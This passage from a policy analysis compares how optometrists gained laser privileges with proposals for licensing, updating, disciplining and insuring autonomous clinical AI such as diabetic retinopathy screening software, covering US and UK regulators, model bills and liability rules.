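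A rate of one bad outcome in 195,000 is implausibly low, because capsulotomy sometimes raises the pressure in the eye or leads to a detached retina, whoever performs it. The figure mostly reflects how little practitioners and patients report. Arkansas told the Office that optometrists must report any undesirable outcome, while Louisiana requires reports only of complications that significantly affect vision. Ophthalmologists don't have to report theirs, so the Office had nothing to compare the figure with. The rarity of malpractice cases is slightly better evidence, since an injured patient can sue whether or not the optometrist reports anything. It makes frequent, severe harm unlikely but reveals little about milder harm.

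The published trials were small. One American study found capsulotomy by optometrists safe and effective, but its rate of adverse events differed from that in a larger study, and its lead author, Nathan Lighthizer, teaches laser courses to optometrists. A British study found initial evidence that optometrists and ophthalmologists get comparable results from trabeculoplasty. The British optometrists worked in hospital clinics under varying degrees of supervision, whereas many American optometrists would work alone.

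The Office found no data on how safely optometrists perform iridotomy (making a hole in the iris), so it advised Utah not to allow the procedure. Tennessee and Vermont have since allowed it.

The Office was willing to let optometrists perform capsulotomy and trabeculoplasty under certain conditions, and offered Utah two ways to allow it. The first was a pilot in the state's regulatory sandbox, which temporarily waives some rules for a supervised trial. A small group of optometrists would use lasers while independent researchers compared their diagnoses, treatment plans and complications with those of ophthalmologists, ideally on the same patients. The second was a law that would expire after four or five years unless optometrists' results met a safety threshold set at the start. Under this law, optometrists would have to report every complication and work with an ophthalmologist, who would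 at least receive notice before each treatment.

The sandbox trial would have produced much better evidence than any state has, though the Office warned that it would be slow and expensive. The expiry date would cost less and is probably more useful. It requires optometrists to produce the data, instead of leaving opponents to persuade a legislature to take away something that optometrists have already trained and paid for. Utah has adopted neither and isn't among the 17 states that allow optometrists to use lasers.

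### Evidence on access

Whether patients find it easier to get treatment is a separate matter. The Utah Office argued that it shouldn't affect the licensing decision, because a state should let anyone who can show competence offer a service, whether or not there is a shortage of providers. But legislators care about access, and it is the main argument for taking any extra risk.

Bae and Sigaud's study is the most direct test, but it covers only capsulotomy. Bae and Sigaud used Medicare claims to compare nine states that changed their laws between 2013 and 2022 with states that never did. If capsulotomies rose faster after a state changed its law than they did in the comparison states, the law was probably responsible. Oklahoma and Kentucky had changed their laws before the data began, so they were left out of this model and compared with other states in 2022 alone.

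| Patients having capsulotomy, per 100,000 people on Medicare | Nine later states, change after the law | Oklahoma and Kentucky, difference from other states in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated by optometrists | 46 more | 343 more |
| Treated by ophthalmologists | No significant change | 200 fewer |
| Treated by either | No significant change | 143 more |

Sigaud told Maine's legislators that wider scope was associated with more patients receiving the procedure. The stronger of the two methods shows that optometrists did more capsulotomies, from a very low base, but it shows no clear rise in the total, so it doesn't support that claim for patients overall. The authors think this method understates the effect because optometrists take years to adapt, which is plausible, since five of the nine states had changed their laws only in 2021 or 2022.

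The 2022 comparison does show that the total rose by 18.5% of the average rate, but it relies on two unusual states. Before any adjustment, Oklahoma had 1,176 capsulotomy patients per 100,000 people on Medicare, Kentucky had 774, and the states without such laws had 689. Oklahoma's ophthalmologists also performed about 40% more cataract surgery than those in states without such laws, and people get clouded capsules after cataract surgery. The comparison adjusts for this, but Oklahoma may differ in other ways that could not be measured. Its estimate that about 96,000 more older Americans would benefit if every state changed its law assumes that the rest of the country would resemble Oklahoma and Kentucky.

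More treatment doesn't always mean better access, either. Some of Oklahoma's extra patients might have gone untreated in another state, but others may not have needed a capsulotomy. Bae and Sigaud consider unnecessary treatment unlikely because the laws allow only medically necessary procedures, but the person who decides whether a procedure is necessary is usually paid for each one. Their data don't include patients' sight before or after treatment.

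The case for rural areas is somewhat better. In the 2022 comparison, the difference between the two early states and the others equaled 32% of the average rate outside metropolitan areas and 21% within them. Research on travel is mixed, according to the same paper. One study in Oklahoma found no significant difference between how far patients drove to optometrists and to ophthalmologists for laser treatment. Another found that about half of the patients who had laser surgery from an optometrist lived more than 30 minutes from the nearest ophthalmologist.

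### New clearances and change plans for software

A company that wants its software to do more applies to the FDA instead of a legislature. Federal rules require a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. A fix that only restores the program to what the agency cleared usually doesn't need one. AEYE-DS needed a new clearance to add a handheld camera. Adding glaucoma detection would be a much bigger change, requiring evidence on a different disease and possibly a new De Novo request.

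This process suits products that rarely change, but a company may want to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

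FDA guidance from December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will reach every user or only some sites
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way the update will go out
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination

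The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover better performance or new sources of the same kind of input, which might include another camera. The indications for retinal products name their cameras, so the FDA would have to accept the new wording in advance. A plan couldn't turn a retinopathy program into a general eye examiner. If the maker wants a change outside the plan, or if an update fails its tests, the ordinary rules apply.

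A change plan could help with a problem like EyeArt's higher rate of false alarms among Black patients in the London study. Under such a plan, a maker could retrain its program on more photographs of Black patients' eyes. The plan might require the new version to be tested on photographs not used in its training, and to raise fewer false alarms among Black patients without missing more disease in any ethnic or age group. If the new version failed this test, clinics would keep the old one.

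Every retinal program already needs a protocol for software changes, which helps the maker decide when to go back to the FDA. A change plan lets the maker release updates without going back. A Kansas law similarly lets the optometry board add laser procedures without new legislation. But Kansas requires a recommendation from a committee that includes ophthalmologists, whereas under a change plan the company tests its own product. The FDA approves the tests beforehand but doesn't have to approve the results before the update is released.

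The pass marks therefore need protection from repeated attempts. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 such versions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh photographs for the final test.

### "L-plates" for AI in Britain

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants a system for new AI models similar to the one for learner drivers in Britain, who put L-plates on the car and drive with a qualified driver beside them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the commission as an independent advisory body in September 2025. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

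The Commission recommends that the MHRA introduce "staged authorisations". According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would enter use "under close supervision and tight guardrails" and would have to show during this stage that they are safe and perform well before gaining "fuller authorisation". HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first stage could involve partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI. These providers would apply extra risk controls and gather the evidence for full authorisation.

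Monitoring would continue after that stage for as long as a device is in use. The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does, and to have stronger enforcement powers, including the power to fine manufacturers. The public would be able to look up safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. No staged authorisation exists yet, though, and on this recommendation the government has so far committed only to "exploring new staged authorisation pathways" (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by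 spring 2027.

The MHRA has run a regulatory sandbox called AI Airlock since 2024. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England used it to test updates designed in advance for a tool based on a large language model. The sandbox's third phase, which opened for applications on the day of the government's response, focuses on monitoring devices already in use.

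Neither MHRA announcement specifies how many patients the first stage would involve, how long it would last or what error rate would end it. Those details matter more than the comparison with learner drivers. Unlike a driving supervisor, who can take the wheel before a crash, a doctor who reviews a sample of results a month later can't intervene before an error does harm. Utah's review of optometrists is a better model in two respects. It would set the safety threshold before the first patient and let the permission lapse if the results fell short.

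It is also unclear whether full authorisation would ever let software act alone. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians". The MHRA could decide that a clinician must review each case even when a program is fully authorised. The staged system would then widen the use of assistive software without leading to autonomy. It would also do little about weak products that skip it. The Commission found that many makers declare their AI products class I, the lowest-risk class, which lets them register the products themselves.

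### One practitioner at a time, or every clinic at once

Tennessee's optometrists will wait almost two years after the governor signed the law before they can legally perform laser treatments, and their skills will change little in that time. An optometrist who proves dangerous with a laser can harm only her own patients, but a software update can change a diagnostic program overnight in every clinic that uses it. If an update lowered the program's sensitivity from 98% to 93%, the program would miss about 61 more cases of referable retinopathy in every 10,000 patients like those in the London study.

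But software is much easier to test before it affects patients. Stein and colleagues had to compare different patients because each eye can have only one first treatment, whereas two versions of a program can read the same photograph. A company could keep using the old version's diagnoses, run the new version on the same photographs without acting on its results, and send every disagreement to expert graders. If the versions disagreed about 300 of 10,000 patients, checking those 300 would show which version missed more disease. The other 9,700 couldn't affect the difference, since the versions would be both right or both wrong about each of them.

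Both versions might have missed the same disease, which would still matter to the patients. No one can detect this from the logs without also examining a random sample of the people both versions cleared. Otherwise a company could report a million screenings and one complaint, which would be evidence about as weak as Utah's count of 195,000 laser treatments.

Software is also easier to restrict again. A legislature that regretted letting optometrists perform laser procedures would have to take work away from people who had trained for it, and they would fight the change. With software, a regulator could order the company to restore the previous version. That would work only if the company had kept the old version and knew which patients the new one had cleared, so any plan that lets a company update its software without prior approval should require both.

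## Who would hold an AI licence and who answers for harm

To discipline an optometrist, a board has to retrain her, restrict her work or stop her from practising, because it can't restore an earlier version of her as a regulator can with software. Several American proposals would extend this kind of discipline to clinical AI by creating a licence that a regulator could revoke. They disagree about who should hold the licence, and therefore about who would be penalised if a patient is harmed.

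### How optometrists answer for their mistakes

Anyone can complain to the General Optical Council about a British optometrist. Under the Opticians Act 1989, the Council can act if misconduct, poor performance, a criminal conviction or ill health makes her unfit to practise. Its staff collect the patient's records and may ask another optometrist for an expert opinion. Two case examiners, one from the profession and one lay person, then decide whether to send the case to a committee for a hearing.

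The committee can put conditions on her registration for up to three years, such as working under supervision. It can also suspend her for up to a year, remove her from the register or fine her up to £50,000. If patients seem to be in immediate danger, an interim order can stop her from working before the hearing.

American state medical boards have similar powers. They can fine clinicians, order retraining, and suspend or revoke licences, according to Penn LDI's online table summarising the proposal by Bressman and colleagues. Boards report these actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which makes it harder for a clinician who loses a licence in one state to start again unnoticed in another.

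In 2012 an optometrist in Ipswich, England, tested the sight of an eight-year-old boy and missed the swelling of his optic nerves, a sign of dangerous pressure in the brain. The boy died five months later. A jury convicted the optometrist of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017, in *R v Rose*. It held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown. The General Optical Council suspended her for nine months in 2018.

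None of this compensates a patient. To get compensation, the patient has to show that the optometrist's care fell below the expected standard and caused the harm. British optometrists must have insurance or similar cover for such claims, and an employer is usually also liable for its staff's negligence. An optometrist can settle a claim and keep practising, or lose her registration without the patient receiving anything.

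### Licensing the AI system

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing the AI system itself. A federal digital board would oversee the scheme, while the FDA would still assess products before they reach the market. A system would have to pass tests for each task and then complete a supervised pilot at an approved health centre. Its licence would list its permitted functions, the patients it could serve and how independently it could act.

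Discipline would closely follow the system for clinicians. According to Penn LDI's table, a board could put an AI system on probation, require a software patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list the systems that boards had disciplined. Every year, the developer would rerun updated tests and report on the system's performance with patients.

State medical boards could handle much of this discipline, with a federal body to coordinate their standards, but it would be awkward for fifty boards to judge the same program. If Ohio suspended it and Kentucky didn't, Kentucky patients would be using software that Ohio's regulators considered unsafe. Optometrists' licences can sensibly differ between states because each optometrist works in only one place at a time.

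In a JAMA paper from April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel prefer a single federal authority. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services and fund it with fees from developers. Bergman told Penn LDI that a primary care system would have to at least match the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. The system would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases.

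A median score is a much higher bar than a pass mark, though an examination is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. The supervised stage is therefore the more useful part of the proposal. A system that completed it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, renewable every year or two. It might be allowed to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe.

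Bergman would make federal certification binding on the states, but let them regulate scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Optometry works roughly like this, with a national examination and separate state scope laws. Binding certification would spare developers from proving competence separately in each state, but it wouldn't by itself make the rules about what the software may do uniform.

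### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute's model bill would license a company to provide clinical services through AI. The August 2026 version divides these services into informational, advisory, supervised and fully autonomous, with matching licences labelled L0 to L3. L0 is a voluntary licence for services that don't need one, while L3 covers services that diagnose or treat without a person supervising each case. A company needs a licence for any fully autonomous service, but it needs one for an advisory service only if the patient's condition is critical or urgent.

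Software such as IDx-DR would probably need an L3 licence. Because it has FDA authorisation, its operator would automatically be eligible for a Class B licence. Class A is for services that don't rely on FDA authorisation. The bill treats these services as medical practice, which states regulate, and compares them to tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. But as the bill acknowledges, a state can't exempt a product from federal device law, so a company that analysed retinal photographs under a Class A licence could still need FDA authorisation.

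A state licensing director would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the director missed the deadline, the company could get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. This licence would last up to 90 days, or until the director decided. An optometrist whose board was slow would normally have to wait. The difference could matter a good deal, because a company that saw 5,000 patients a day would see 450,000 in 90 days.

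Ordinary provisional licences would last two years unless the company qualified for a full one sooner. The director could cap the number of patients, restrict the places or diseases covered, or require physicians to review the first cases. However, the limits on patient numbers and places wouldn't apply to patients in several "high-need" groups who consented and had a physician's referral or attestation. One group is people at high risk of a disease that the software is designed to detect. The 55-year-old woman with diabetes would qualify for retinopathy screening, as might most of a retinal screening company's patients, so a cap on patient numbers might have very little effect.

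The bill also gives companies a generous scope. An act is within a company's scope if the bill and the licence allow it, it fits the software's "validated technical specifications, training data, intended use case", and it meets the standard of care. The company submits those specifications itself. The bill presumes an AI service is lawful unless someone identifies a specific safety risk supported by data, which is the reverse of the usual rule for optometrists.

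The Cicero bill would make it hard to tighten the limits on AI. Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do would need a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor appoints and can dismiss at will. Four members would be experts in fields such as AI, health technology, ethics and patient safety. A restriction needs six votes, so those four could block it even if all the clinicians and the public member supported it. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. In Kansas, by contrast, the mixed committee makes it hard to lengthen the list of laser procedures for optometrists.

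In its defence, the Institute argues that existing professions use safety rules to protect their income, and the history of optometry law gives this argument some support. But a two-thirds rule blocks good restrictions as effectively as self-interested ones. Nonalgorithmic, a physician's blog, points out that the bill also protects AI companies' economic interests. The two-thirds rule doesn't apply to discipline, so the director could suspend a single company without the board's approval, though the company could challenge the decision in court.

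### Iowa's bill and the bill in Congress

The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766*, which failed, came from an earlier version of the Cicero model. It would have let an eleven-member board grant and revoke licences itself. The board would have had one physician, one pharmacist, one nurse and one psychologist, but no seat for an optometrist or ophthalmologist, although retinal screening is among the oldest uses of autonomous diagnosis. Four seats were again for experts in technology, health administration and similar fields. A restriction would have needed eight votes, so these four members could have blocked one here too.

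The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if a state authorises the AI and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in the House in January 2025, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It hasn't become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. The bill would remove a federal obstacle but wouldn't create a licence, so each state would have to decide what to require of an AI prescriber and how to discipline it.

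| Proposal | Who or what gets permission | Who decides | What limits the scope | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The AI system | A federal digital board; state medical boards could handle discipline | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Clinician and institution, or the developer when the system acts more independently |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | The AI system, in a particular setting | A new federal office | Defined tasks, with regular renewal | The institution using it has "real responsibility" |
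| Cicero Institute | A company | A state licensing director | The autonomy level, and the use the company has validated | The company, with a cap on some damages at first |
| Iowa General Assembly | A company | A new state board | Much the same as the Cicero bill | The company, with a similar cap |
| Healthy Technology Act | The AI, as a prescriber | The state and the FDA | State law and the FDA's authorisation | Left to other law |

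Licensing a company helps patients hold it responsible for harm. Under both state bills, a patient who reasonably relies on a licensed service has a provider–patient relationship with the company, so the company owes her a professional duty and she can sue if it breaches that duty. A company that only sells software to clinics could argue that it never treated her. Licensing only the AI system doesn't solve this problem, because the system has no money and someone else would still have to pay.

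### The AMA's alternative

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to authorise what AI does without making the AI a practitioner. In October 2026, it published a framework for AI agents, which can complete multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework covers four questions, including what the agent may do and who is responsible for it. Its principle, according to Nonalgorithmic, is that an AI system has to earn its clinical role with evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. The framework does speak of "licensure", but a footnote defines this as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity".

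Unlike a physician's licence, authorisation for one function covers only that function. A retinal program could be authorised to detect retinopathy and nothing else, however well it recognised glaucoma.

How far the AMA would let AI act alone is less clear. In June its members adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to an AMA press release. The AMA adopted another policy in November and announced it under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". These policies fit with the October framework if a physician always oversees the authorised function, but they are hard to reconcile with autonomous software such as IDx-DR.

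The AMA also has a professional interest here, because its members would lose work to autonomous AI, as ophthalmologists could to optometrists with lasers. That doesn't make the framework wrong, and paying attention to each function is the most useful idea in the debate. But the AMA can't license or discipline anything, so a legislature or regulator would have to adopt the framework before it could bind an AI company.

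### The medical boards' draft

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is closer to those with that power because it represents the boards that license physicians. In guidance for its members, FSMB (2024) emphasised human accountability for the use of AI. It later set up a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI tools and the state sandboxes testing them, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*.

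Some physicians feared that this could lead to independent licences for AI. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), prepared for the association's 2026 annual meeting, called for model legislation to stop the FSMB from "enabling" such licences for AI "providers". The FSMB was a slightly odd target because it only advises, and a state would need its own legislation to create such a licence.

In December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations have no force unless state boards adopt them. *State Medical Boards Demand Authority Over AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a draft that would hold autonomous AI to the legal standards that apply to physicians. A system would need FDA clearance,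 a supervised trial where it will be used, and an entry in a national tracking database. Comments are open until February 2027. Yesil is a physician who runs a health-AI company, and so treats AI developers' worries about delay sympathetically.

Under the draft's "human-on-the-loop" approach, clinicians would supervise the system and be liable for its performance, but wouldn't approve each routine decision. This would give patients an identifiable person to complain about and give boards a licence they could act against. It could also be quite unfair to the clinician. A family doctor who supervises retinal software can check that her staff use the right camera and that referrals go out, but she usually can't tell from a photograph that the software has missed a bleed.

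The AMA's liability brief, released two weeks after its framework, has a better rule for such cases. According to Nonalgorithmic, it makes each party's responsibility depend on how much authority and information that party had, and on whether it could have prevented or reduced the harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes separate duties for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The developer would be responsible if a faulty update made the software miss the bleed, and the clinic would be responsible if it had used an unsuitable camera. The doctor would answer for ignoring a positive result, because she could have acted on it.

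Some harm would still have several causes. Suppose an update works badly with older patients, the company warns its customers by email, and a clinic doesn't read the email for a month. The company and the clinic could each reasonably blame the other, and the patient would have to sue both.

### Disciplining software

Optometrists want to keep their licences and reputations, so the threat of discipline makes them more careful even if nobody ever complains about them. Software has no such motive, so putting a program on probation does not change how it reads photographs unless somebody modifies it.

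Penalties give the company something to lose only if they are large enough. Iowa's bill allowed civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation per day. Suppose a company earns $40 from each of a million screenings a year. One violation lasting the whole year would cost it at most $365,000, less than 1% of its $40 million in revenue. If the board counted each of 1,000 missed diagnoses as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $1 million a day. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations, so the same failures could be a minor expense or bankrupt the company.

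A company can also escape its record more easily than a person can. An optometrist whom the Council has removed from the register can't return as somebody else, but if a company loses its licence, its owners can form a new company. The Cicero and Iowa bills both require criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of an applicant. The checks would catch fraudsters but not someone whose last product was dangerous. A regulator should also ask about the owners' earlier licences and consider whether the new company uses the same software.

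Other disciplinary measures work better on software than on people. If a program misses too much disease in people over 75, a regulator can order the company to block its use for them. The block can take effect in every clinic within hours, and it will work every time if the program has the patient's correct date of birth. An optometrist under a similar restriction has to remember it, and someone has to check that she follows it.

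Investigation can be easier too. An optometrist may not remember a patient she saw two years ago, whereas an investigator can run the same version of a program on the same photograph and see whether it makes the same mistake. The Cicero and Iowa bills require companies to keep a copy of each version for this purpose. But Iowa's bill requires this for only two years after the company first deploys the version, so the company could lawfully delete the copy while clinics were still using that version, unless an investigation had begun. The Cicero bill exempts components that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which could be the part that made the mistake.

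The most valuable order a regulator could give is to recheck old cases. If a corrected version exists and clinics have kept their photographs, the company can run it on everyone the faulty version cleared and call back those who were cleared wrongly. If an optometrist had made the errors, colleagues would have to review her records by hand, and those records would omit some of the signs she overlooked.

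Withdrawing a program also harms people who relied on it. If software screens a million people a year and a regulator suspends it for three months, about 250,000 people lose their appointments unless somebody else can screen them. If 10% of them have the disease, that is about 25,000 people. A regulator might reasonably leave a slightly worse program in use while the company repairs it, and the company would know this. The Cicero bill requires a plan for a company's closure or loss of its licence, but the details are mostly about transferring patients' data. A better plan would also name the clinicians or the rival program that would take over the screening.

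### One percentage point in a million screenings

Suppose a program screens a million people, 100,000 of whom have the disease. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, it misses 11,000 cases instead of 10,000.

By comparison, an optometrist might examine 3,000 people a year, 300 of whom have the disease. If her sensitivity dropped from 90% to 70%, she would miss 60 more cases a year, a serious failure that colleagues or patients might well notice. She would still need nearly 17 years to miss as many extra cases as the software would miss in one year if its sensitivity fell by one percentage point.

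This comparison is a little unfair to the software, because a million people would need about 333 such optometrists, and some of them would fail too. If each has a 1% chance in any year of that 20-point drop, on average about three would fail in a year, and together they would miss about 200 extra cases. Software with the same 1% chance of the same drop would also miss an average of 200 extra cases a year, but it would miss no extra cases in 99 years out of 100 and 20,000 in the other.

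Licensing boards are designed for professions like optometry, where complaints arrive fairly steadily and concern different people. A board can remove the worst optometrists without disrupting everyone else's care. If a single AI program were dominant, years without complaints would be poor evidence that its next update was safe.

Identical copies of the software also make second opinions less useful. A patient who distrusts one optometrist can see another, who may notice what the first missed. But if a second clinic uses the same software as the first on a similar photograph, the software will probably make the same mistake. It may repeat the mistake at the next annual screening, until the disease becomes more obvious.

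A one-point decline in sensitivity is hard for a single clinic to notice. A practice that screens 2,000 people a year would have about 200 cases and miss two more than before. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a regulator would need reliable diagnoses for roughly 7,000 people with the disease, which means independently checking about 70,000 patients. That is feasible for a national programme or a large company, but not for a typical optometry board. Iowa's bill would have collected reports of harm as part of an annual performance report, and a program can clear many patients between reports.

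Regulators could limit the damage by releasing updates to a few clinics first, or by having a different company's program read a random sample of the photographs. The second program probably wouldn't make all the same mistakes.

### Insurance for a thousand patients

Insurance designed for one practitioner would pay little per patient if an AI system harmed many. Iowa's bill required a company to have cover equivalent to a human specialist's. The Cicero bill gives $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total as an example. If 1,000 patients had valid claims for missed diagnoses, $3 million would pay $3,000 each. An insurer might argue that one faulty update was one occurrence, which would reduce the payment to $1,000 each. The minimum $50,000 bond that both bills require would add $50 each.

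The Cicero bill tells the state to consider how many patients the company serves, so a sensible director could require much more insurance cover. Iowa's bill lacked this provision. Insurers would probably charge a lot for this cover because a million patients would depend on one program, so their risks couldn't be pooled like those of 333 optometrists who make mistakes independently.

Both bills cap only non-economic damages, such as those for pain, and only while the company has a provisional licence or is in the sandbox. The caps don't apply to gross negligence, and Iowa would have used the cap that already protects human providers. The case for even a narrow cap to encourage new companies is weak, because patients who try an unproven service are already taking more of a risk.

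Both bills also protect the physician whom each company must appoint as medical director. She would oversee safety and referrals but not examine each patient, so it is fair not to hold her liable for every wrong result. The Cicero bill removes automatic liability for the software's outputs but seems to leave her responsible for careless oversight. Iowa's wording is broader, and she might have used it to avoid that responsibility too.

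Deciding what counts as a mistake is harder. IDx-DR missed about 13% of cases in its trial, and the FDA authorised it knowing this. If a court asks whether the program performed as well as the company promised, most patients whose disease it missed will get nothing. If the court asks whether a careful optometrist would have seen the disease in that photograph, some will win even when the program is better than optometrists on average, because it may well miss an obvious bleed while catching a dozen faint ones that people overlook.

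Compensating harmed patients regardless of fault would avoid this. Suppose a program screens a million people and misses 13,000 cases, and 1% of those patients are seriously harmed by the miss. Paying each of these 130 people $200,000 would cost $26 million, or $26 per screening. The real figures could be very different, but the company could estimate them from its own data and include the cost in its price. Missing fewer cases would then increase its profit. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the makers of autonomous diagnostic software should be liable for its performance.

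Bressman and colleagues would also move liability to developers as software becomes more independent. However, they would hold the clinician and institution liable for high-risk functions, and they give lower-risk functions as the example of where developers should pay. This leaves unclear who is liable for software that is both independent and high-risk, such as a program that diagnosed glaucoma without a clinician. The developer should pay for such a program's errors, since nobody else would have been in a position to catch them.

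### Legal personality and liability in the UK

Software isn't a legal person in the UK, so it can't own money, be a defendant or join a professional register. In the 2023 patent case *Thaler v Comptroller-General*, the Supreme Court held that an AI system couldn't be an inventor because an inventor must be human. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but called the idea radical and didn't recommend it.

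Giving an AI system legal personality wouldn't help patients much. If they could sue the system, the company would still have to supply its assets or insurance. Patients might even be worse off if the company could argue that the system was responsible and the system had only a small fund. Companies can already be sued and fined, and the General Optical Council disciplines businesses as well as individuals on its register. If Britain wanted a licence like Cicero's, it could build on that register.

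Under current law, if autonomous software missed a British patient's disease, she would usually have to prove that someone was negligent. Her optometrist might be liable for choosing a poor program or relying on it unreasonably, and her clinic for using it badly. Proving that the developer was negligent would require technical evidence that few patients could obtain alone. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025) reports similar concerns about who is accountable when medical AI fails.

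The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But it was written for physical goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers software that a clinic downloads or uses online. The Law Commission began reviewing product liability in 2025. The European Union's new rules expressly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

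Britain has a simpler rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A similar rule would suit autonomous diagnosis. The woman with diabetes could claim from one insurer, and the developer and the clinic could argue afterwards about whether the update or the camera was to blame.
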